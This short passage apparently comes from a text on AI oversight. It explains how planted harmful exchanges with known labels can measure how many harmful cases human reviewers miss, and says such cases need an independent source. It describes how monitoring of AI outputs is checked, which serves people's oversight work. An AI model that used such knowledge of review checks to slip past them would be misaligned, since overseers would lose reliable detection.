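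Planted cases can also test human reviewers. If a developer hides 100 known harmful exchanges among the ones reviewers are labelling and the reviewers overlook 20, they probably also miss about 20% of the other harmful exchanges of that kind. For either use, the planted cases need to come from experts or another source independent of the teacher.
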